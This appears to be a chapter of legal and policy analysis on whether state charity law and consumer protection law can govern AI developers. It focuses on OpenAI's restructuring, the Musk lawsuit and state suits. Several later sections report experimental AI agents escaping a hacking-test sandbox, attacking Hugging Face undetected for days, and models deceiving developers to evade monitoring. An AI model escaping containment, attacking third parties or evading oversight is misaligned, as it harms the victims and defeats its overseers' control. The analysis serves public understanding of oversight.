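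Calling loss of control a consumer issue may bring in officials who would not have listened otherwise. It may also use up effort, tie safety advocates to causes they would not have chosen, or persuade lawmakers that a law about teenagers and chatbots has solved the problem. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, who is skeptical of Florida's claims, thinks the state's suit will influence lawmakers whether it wins or loses, by drawing their attention to problems that supposedly deserve a statute. If he is right, the lawsuits are already helping to shape the next round of laws, and the choice of what to put in a complaint matters long before any judge rules on it.

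## Can charity law bind an AI developer?

Charity law has given state officials more say over how an AI company governs itself than any other general law, but only at OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A decade later, when OpenAI tried to free its business from the nonprofit's control, it needed two attorneys general not to object, and they used their position to bargain over safety.

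### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners, and its money and property must serve the purpose written in its founding documents. California's courts treat a charitable corporation's assets as a *charitable trust*, which its directors manage for the public much as a trustee manages an inheritance for a child. OpenAI had pledged that its "assets are irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

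A charity's directors may sell its assets, but they must get a fair price and keep the proceeds in the charity. They must put its purpose ahead of anyone's private interest (the duty of loyalty) and inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care). If a charity abandons its purpose, a court can move its assets to another charity with a similar purpose. Public Citizen's 2024 *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* was an early call for California to do this to OpenAI. The group wanted the money, which it estimated in the billions, to go to foundations working on AI ethics and safety.

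If the directors of an ordinary company break their duties, its shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so the state sues on their behalf. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, the attorney general is the main supervisor of charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. A charity's own directors and officers can also sue, and so can a *relator*, a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to bring the case.

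Almost nobody else has standing to sue, and donors generally don't. Once a donor has made a gift, the money belongs to the charity, and courts don't want charities to spend it defending themselves against disappointed donors. A donor can sue, however, if they attached definite terms to the gift and so created a trust of their own. Elon Musk relied on this exception when he sued OpenAI. Everyone else who thought OpenAI was betraying its mission had to persuade an attorney general to act.

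### The December 2024 plan and the campaigns against it

OpenAI had already changed its structure once, in 2019, when the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, investors and employees could earn only up to a cap, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

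By October 2024, OpenAI reportedly planned to convert into an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9. On December 27, OpenAI published its plan, under which the new PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

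Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the plan would also have ended the attorneys general's oversight of the company. They supervise charities, and have authority over a company only to the extent that a charity controls it. If the nonprofit had become a minority shareholder with a grants program, Jennings and California's Rob Bonta would have supervised the grants but not the company.

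Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, ran the Not For Private Gain campaign with two lawyers from LASST and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. In April 2025 they published an open letter asking the two attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits including the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. Its precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

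These two demands don't fit together well. If EyesOnOpenAI had won everything it asked for, California would have gained an enormous independent foundation, but the state would have lost its authority over the company building the models. A group that works on poverty or education might welcome that result. For someone worried about losing control of AI, it would be close to the worst outcome, because the attorney general would have traded a veto over a dangerous release for grant money. The two campaigns could work together in the spring of 2025 because both opposed the December plan and neither had to decide what should replace it.

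On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says this followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI credited its discussions with both offices and with civic leaders. Musk was also suing, and his $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets in February had made it hard to defend a low valuation of the nonprofit's stake. The attorneys general probably mattered most, since they were the officials with clear authority to challenge the deal. It is harder to tell how much the campaigns added, but they did give the attorneys general legal arguments and evidence that many Californians cared.

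Ten days later OpenAI sent Bonta its defense against the EyesOnOpenAI petition. It mainly argued that the nonprofit's assets were principally its shares in the for-profit subsidiary, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. The nonprofit had transferred other assets in 2019, it said, but in exchange for a stake that an independent valuation found to be fair. OpenAI also argued that the court cases in the petition involved telemarketers who solicited donations under false pretenses and charities that gave property to their own members, and that the 1990s health insurance conversions had relied on a statute specific to health facilities. It cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as a nonprofit that lawfully pursues its mission through a company it controls.

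OpenAI also argued that it had to change its structure to raise money. Many investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of that structure, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change. Meanwhile, Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI warned in the letter that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might end up with AGI.

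The fair-value argument is good as far as money is concerned, because a charity may sell an asset at a fair price and judges are reluctant to second-guess an independent valuation. But if the charity's purpose was to control AGI, no payment can make up for giving up that control. Much of the rest of the letter worked only because OpenAI had just changed its plans. It accused the petitioners of opposing a restructuring that nobody was considering, although OpenAI had proposed something very similar in December and dropped it on May 5.

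The letter also put off the question of how far Bonta's authority over OpenAI extended. That question could have been awkward for him, because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation and the law of the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its internal affairs. OpenAI said there was no point in arguing over the limits of his authority while the two sides were cooperating, so no court had to decide the question.

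### What OpenAI signed

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), dated October 27, is a contract in which OpenAI made a series of commitments and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to its recapitalization. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with closely matching conditions the next day, and OpenAI completed the deal. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, sits above a new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

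Paragraph 8 is the most unusual term for a company of this size. On safety and security issues, it requires OpenAI's directors to skip the balancing that a PBC normally requires and consider only the mission, without regard to "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it binds directors under corporate law as well as contract. Its weakness is that the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues" beyond including whatever the safety committee decides. Whether to withhold a dangerous model is plainly such an issue, but how fast to train the next one, or how hard to lobby against a safety bill, might or might not be. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule didn't expressly cover lobbying.

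Paragraphs 9 to 11 deal with the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee must remain part of the nonprofit. Under paragraph 9, the PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the deal closed, so outsiders could not tell what the current practice was.

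Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's. The chair can attend all PBC board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the position. Under paragraph 11, the committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit must notify Bonta before making any material change to this authority.

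This power, if the committee uses it, is stronger than anything in SB 53, which leaves release decisions to developers. But paragraph 11 explicitly grants power only over releases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, which might let it stop a training run, but the memorandum does not explicitly grant that power.

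Paragraphs 18 to 20 are about supervision. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information" on its operations and its progress toward the mission. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

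- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that takes away its sole right to appoint PBC directors, or materially weakens its special class of shares
- moving either headquarters out of California

Paragraph 20 lets Bonta hire experts to review these transactions and recover the reasonable cost. If a notice leaves out material facts, it doesn't count as filed.

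The attorney general gets notice of a change but cannot veto it, and after 21 days would have to persuade a court to stop it. The nonprofit pays for the experts, so charitable money funds the supervision. California can recover these costs only for reviews of transactions under paragraph 19. It has to find and pay its own experts for everyday questions about whether OpenAI tests its models safely.

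Bonta's promise in paragraph 22 not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI left out something material, he could argue that the promise no longer holds. But he would be trying to undo a finished transaction with tens of billions of dollars of other people's money in it, which is far harder than blocking one in advance. In paragraph 24, both sides accept the San Francisco Superior Court's authority over disputes about the agreement, which helps California because OpenAI can no longer argue that they belong in Delaware.

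The memorandum sets no penalties, though, and it isn't a court order, so an attorney general who wanted to enforce it would have to file a new lawsuit and prove a breach of contract. But OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent (paragraph 27), and both sides remain free to sue over anything else (paragraph 23).

Some of the terms have little to do with charity or safety. The opening recitals praise OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in California, and in paragraph 1 the company commits to keeping its headquarters there. Bonta's summary in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists staying in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety. An elected official negotiating for the public has several goals, so safety advocates can't assume that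 theirs will always come first.

### The plan, the outcome and what was lost

Most of the comparisons below come from Not For Private Gain. Its organizers called the result inherently contrary to the charitable mission but still much better than the December plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
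| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole enterprise | That of a minority shareholder | Approval of safety decisions; appoints PBC directors and can remove them |
| Attorney general's reach | Everything the nonprofit controlled | Almost nothing at the company | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit governs AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

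The loss of AGI governance matters most, given the charity's purpose. Under the old structure, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to commercialize it. The nonprofit no longer has that option. It can still block an unsafe release, but it has no general right to decide who gets AGI or on what terms.

OpenAI also removed its profit caps, after promising that any extraordinary profits from AGI would go to the public through the nonprofit. The foundation instead has its 26% stake and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps or the warrant for an outsider to say whether the trade was fair. Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant could affect the judgment of the body that can halt a release, which now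 has a large financial reason to want the company to grow quickly.

OpenAI agreed to keep its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it would be difficult to enforce.

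Other shareholders also gained the power to remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The foundation's holding has since fallen to about 22.5%, which lowers that figure to 86%. The threshold is still high, but it falls each time OpenAI issues new shares.

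The new arrangement should be compared with how the old structure worked in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its full legal control to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was back within days after nearly all the employees supported him, and several of the directors who had removed him left. The control that the nonprofit gave up in 2025 had already failed the one time its board tested it. A narrower power that an attorney general can enforce could prove more useful, but only if the attorney general is prepared to sue.

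### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August. In April 2025 Attorney General Bonta's office refused to make him a relator, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, so he had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

His two main claims were that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity's assets to private profit, and that they had been unjustly enriched by doing so. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit, both men removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

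The trust claim depended on whether Musk's donations had come with conditions. OpenAI's lawyers said there were none, which would mean that Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the question a toss-up in March 2025, when she refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring before trial.

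She tried the case in Oakland in the spring of 2026 with an advisory jury. The judge decides claims of this type, and the jury's verdict is a recommendation. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of, and OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019. The judge accepted the verdict immediately and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

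The verdict form put the time limits first, and the jurors never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI won, but no court has found that it kept to its charitable purpose. The verdict left open whether OpenAI's founders created an enforceable trust and whether the 2019 restructuring broke it.

The time limit is also less of an obstacle for the state than it was for Musk. California law gives the attorney general ten years to bring this type of case, so the state could still challenge the 2019 restructuring until 2029. Bonta's promise not to object covers only the 2025 recapitalization, and the memorandum reserves the rest of his rights. He has not brought such a case, and if he did, he would have to explain why he was suing after allowing the recapitalization.

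The jury heard a little about the dangers of AI. The judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by them, according to ABC News, and she ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's only expert witness on the technology. He told jurors about cybersecurity threats and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He also said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity, SecurityWeek reported. But his evidence didn't show that OpenAI had broken any specific founding commitment, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out.

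Any charity case would have this problem. A court asks what purpose the charity had and whether its directors used its assets for something else, and the answers don't establish whether what it built is dangerous. Evidence about danger becomes relevant only when the purpose includes safety, and even then courts usually give directors wide latitude in how they pursue it. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum is valuable partly because it would make such evidence relevant in a later case. An attorney general could ask whether the directors considered money in a safety decision, and the risks they knew about would be central to the answer.

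Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk knew enough to sue. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks appeals of rulings on time limits very rarely succeed. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only another trial.

### The first year

In October 2026, a year after the deal, its critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They had told Bonta in May that the structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight, so they weren't neutral.

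The foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. Under paragraph 14 the nonprofit had a year to find one director besides Kolter who would serve only on its own board. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. He led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on AI safety. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July.

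The *Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as a public relations move in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and the timing does suggest that. But few people are better qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a year earlier Not For Private Gain had listed appointing an independent director with relevant expertise as one of its five signs of good faith. OpenAI did that, whatever its motive. The critics have a stronger argument about votes. Christiano and Kolter can ask hard questions and resign publicly, but the other nine directors can outvote them on anything that goes to the full board.

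The overlap is a problem because the two roles can conflict. These nine people must put humanity first as foundation directors, but as PBC directors they must also consider investors on everything except safety. Not For Private Gain questioned whether even conscientious people could keep the roles apart. The memorandum addresses this with annual training on fiduciary duties, given by outside counsel and the PBC's own compliance officer. However, the overlap might help an attorney general in court. Delaware judges normally defer to directors' decisions, but they look much harder at decisions by people with duties to both sides, so a safety decision made by nine conflicted directors would be easier to challenge than one made by a separate board.

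Personal financial interests add to the problem. The *Report Card* draws on documents from Musk's trial. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. When OpenAI defended its plans to Bonta in May 2025, it listed both D'Angelo and Taylor as independent directors. Paragraph 15 requires that a majority of the PBC's board have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides who meets that standard. Bonta could press OpenAI on this under the existing agreement.

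The *Report Card* is less reliable on safety. It reports that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, but that change was to the short mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing, and the memorandum binds OpenAI to the version in its certificate of incorporation. It also blames OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since then, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone by the end of 2024. And it claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but no paragraph does. The closest is paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to provide whatever staff and resources the foundation reasonably asks for and gives the foundation the last word if they disagree. The committee gets this help only if the foundation asks for it.

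The Hugging Face attack was the first real test of whether any of this made OpenAI more careful, and the results are not encouraging. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A committee responsible for the safety of model development either didn't know that the test environment was leaking or didn't stop the tests.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to have freely shared the information promised in paragraph 18. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Six weeks later he complained in court that OpenAI had thwarted him. OpenAI's lawyers might answer that the promise was about regular briefings, and a company under investigation has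 good reason to be careful about what it hands over. Still, if Bonta's right to timely information had been working, he shouldn't have had to learn so much from subpoenas and the press.

When Bonta did sue, in November, he named the foundation as a defendant but relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law instead of charity law. That makes sense for a prosecutor, because those laws don't require him to prove what the directors were thinking. Under charity law he could ask a court to remove directors or enforce their duties, but he would first have to show that they had put something ahead of the mission. One year is a short time, and he can still add a charity claim later. For now, the memorandum seems more useful for getting OpenAI to talk than for taking action against it after something has gone wrong.

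### Why it reaches only OpenAI

No charity controls the AI work of Google, Meta, Microsoft or Anthropic. Anthropic has been a PBC from the start. xAI also began as a PBC, and OpenAI pointed out in its letter to Bonta that xAI had no charitable mission. A PBC has a public purpose, but shareholders hold the right to enforce it. An attorney general who thought one of these companies had betrayed its stated purpose would have no charity to supervise, but could use consumer law if the company had misled the public.

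There are also unlikely to be many more such companies. Founders of a new AI developer can see that OpenAI's nonprofit origins led to a year of negotiations with two states, a permanent agreement with one of them and a three-week trial. A lawyer advising them would probably recommend an ordinary company, perhaps with a public benefit clause. So a tougher charity law would do more to discourage founders from making OpenAI's original promise than to make other developers keep theirs. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation fears instead that startups will use nonprofit status to avoid taxes and drop it once they become valuable. Either could happen, depending on whether founders think the attorneys general were strict or lenient.

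It is still unclear whether the law binds OpenAI itself. The best evidence that it does would be a case in which the safety committee stopped or delayed a release that the company's own thresholds allowed, and OpenAI's managers accepted the decision at a real commercial cost. Such a case might never become public, so Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it makes each important decision. Bonta or Jennings would need those records to check whether the directors had considered only the mission, as paragraph 8 requires.

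A lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court over the memorandum would also be informative, because nobody yet knows how a judge would interpret "safety and security issues" or what remedy a judge would order. A 21-day notice that led to a change in a transaction would be informative too. If OpenAI goes public, as it has been preparing to do, its directors will face thousands of new shareholders and a daily share price, and the foundation's holding will probably shrink further. A decision to halt a major release in the months after going public would be much better evidence than anything in the first year.

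## Can consumer protection law reach how AI models are built?

Charity law gave officials a way to oversee one AI developer, but consumer protection law applies to all of them, because each sells something to the public or gives it away to win customers. It already covers a developer's claims about how it builds and tests its models, since a false claim about how a product is made can be as unlawful as a false claim about the product. Nobody yet knows whether it also covers how a company builds and tests its models when the company has made no promises about that.

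### What the law forbids

Every state bans deceptive business practices by statute, and most ban unfair ones too. Legislators modeled many of these statutes on the federal ban that the FTC enforces, and state judges often borrow the FTC's definitions.

A practice is deceptive if it includes a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The government generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or find a customer who believed the claim, although some states reserve penalties for willful violations.

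A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the definition Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC apply this test to the Wyndham hotel chain, whose weak computer security had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment card details. Wyndham is probably the nearest precedent for a suit over badly contained AI agents, because the case concerned carelessness inside the company. But the people injured were Wyndham's own customers, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

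California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) has three prongs, and a plaintiff needs only one of them:

- *Unlawful* practices are those that some other law already forbids. The UCL borrows the violation and adds its own remedies. In private suits against OpenAI, for example, plaintiffs have argued that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license, a claim that McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, called unconventional.
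- *Fraudulent* practices are those likely to deceive members of the public, which is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud.
- *Unfair* practices have no settled definition in consumer cases. Some California courts weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice. Others ask whether the practice offends a policy that legislators have already written into law, and others use the federal test.

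The state's Supreme Court noted this disagreement in 2020 and left it unresolved. A judge who weighs harm against usefulness can rule against reckless testing directly, but one who looks for an existing policy will need legislation that requires AI companies to contain their models. That judge will probably turn to SB 53, which has little on containment.

Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal doctrine. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is anything that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property, and it is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. A classic example is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. Officials can ask a judge to order the factory to stop or to pay for the cleanup.

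States have tried to apply nuisance law to products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for the cost of clearing lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer has no control over a product after selling it. That objection has little force against a company running its own agents on its own computers. OpenAI's test environment seems closer to a factory than to a product already sold, so nuisance law may fit unreleased models better than released ones.

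### Who may sue, and how a nonprofit can

California's attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue on the public's behalf under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They can ask for an injunction, civil penalties, and restitution, which means giving back what customers lost. A judge decides the case without a jury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2020.

Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or restitution under the UCL, but not damages or penalties. They must have lost money or property, which would seem to rule out an advocacy group, since it may never have bought anything from the company it wants to sue.

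*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gave such groups a way to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping members respond. The state's Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss of money or property, because the association pays its staff and could have used the time for something else. The two main conditions are that the group must be protecting a mission it already had and that the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

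The nonprofits that sued five AI developers on November 12, 2026, rely on this kind of loss. They say the threat from the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The argument probably works better for some of them than for others. Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer issues since the 1970s, and the Heat Initiative works on children's safety online, so both can point to projects that AI displaced. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about advanced AI, so a judge may well ask what other work the threat diverted it from.

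The companies will also cite a 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that medical groups couldn't challenge an abortion drug on the basis of what they had spent opposing it. That ruling concerns federal courts and doesn't bind California's. But the UCL's standing rule borrows the federal phrase "injury in fact", so the companies can ask California judges to read *Aetna* narrowly in light of the ruling.

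### From chatbots to test environments

The attorneys general focused first on children. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about chatbots that held sexualized conversations with minors. In January 2026, California began investigating sexual images that people had made of others with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to prevent such images.

Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot that same month, against the maker of Character.AI. Two lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm that defends companies in such matters, analyzed it that May in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the company presented the service as appropriate for minors even though its age checks and filters barely worked, and that chatbots designed to seem human encouraged self-harm.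 The state is seeking penalties, a permanent injunction and the company's profits from the conduct. These claims all concern a released product and the people who used it. The O'Melveny lawyers thought other states could easily adapt the theory to their own statutes.

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, in the first state suit against the company. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also names Altman personally. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI as well, and Rinkerman (2026) discusses the investigation in a survey of chatbot liability.

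Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT as a product, and it opens by disputing an item on OpenAI's page for parents. But the state also treats OpenAI's description of its mission, in which safety is "core", as a marketing claim. That extends the case from what ChatGPT does to how the company behaves. The state expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. In September, Florida asked in the same case for a ban on new models without outside oversight.

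Ten days after Florida sued, news broke that 42 attorneys general were jointly investigating OpenAI. New York subpoenaed information about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. It also sought information about deep-learning models and internal company policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

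After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman on August 3. Their letter hardly mentions chatbots or children. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any concerns staff had raised about testing, and to protect employees who reported problems. They also told it to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The letter had no legal force, and its legal theory is thin. It says OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy statutes, without naming them. But this was the first time a group of states had told an AI company to halt a type of research.

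Six of those 15 states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) sued OpenAI on October 14, along with Arizona and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The complaints still focus mainly on children, but the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking its safety testing was adequate.

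Idaho went furthest. Its lawyers wrote that the public "has suffered irreparable harm", and listed lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune). The last claim is striking in a suit under a state consumer statute, but it may have little legal effect, because a judge could rule for Idaho on every count without deciding whether the threat exists. Idaho doesn't need to prove any such threat to win on deception. To win on unfairness under the federal test, it would need to show a likely injury, and "plausible" is weaker than "likely".

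OpenAI has answered that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models found nothing close to the July incident. Those protections could matter in court because judges grant injunctions to prevent future harm, and all the allegations about children may predate August, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the new version is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

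### The Hugging Face attack and the gap in SB 53

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. After the agents escaped, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the functioning and availability of its products.

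California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute has four categories of reportable incident, and the attack fell outside all of them, though for one category this is arguable. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by a loss of control or by the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack fell well short of the law's threshold for such a risk. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic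 risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

The last exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke deception in order to study it, and the state doesn't want a report every time they succeed. But OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to escape. A regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover an escape. It would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is a lot to establish within the 15 days the law gives a developer to report.

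SB 53 might also apply in another way, because it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalizes large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. Bonta could in principle use those provisions, but they also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, and they excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith. The UCL and nuisance law have no catastrophic-risk threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong and that the work isn't done.

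### One claim, step by step

California's suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Attorney General Bonta has to convince a judge that OpenAI's statements about testing were likely to deceive the public. The table lists his office's main allegations, what each would help to prove, and how OpenAI's lawyers would probably reply.

| What the state alleges | What it helps to prove | A likely reply |
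|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, in secure environments with robust monitoring | The company made factual claims in the course of business | These were general statements about goals, too vague to mislead anyone |
| It removed protections during tests, and missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had got out | The claim of strict control was false | A test of hacking ability needs those filters off, and the containment failed in a way nobody expected |
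| It learned of the attack days later, from the victim | The claim of robust monitoring was false | One failure, however bad, doesn't make a general description untrue |
| It admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed 27 publicly | It left out facts that would have changed the public's impression | The two numbers use different definitions, or come from different stages of an unfinished review |
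| It addressed its assurances to users as well as the public | The claims were material | Nobody chooses a chatbot by how its maker tests unreleased models |

The second and third rows look strongest for the state. Judges often dismiss words like "robust" as sales talk, but a company either has constant oversight or it doesn't, and OpenAI itself says it didn't know. The gap between 80 and 27 is the most quotable allegation but may be the weakest, because it depends on what each side counted. Bonta will need the underlying records, which he says OpenAI has refused to hand over.

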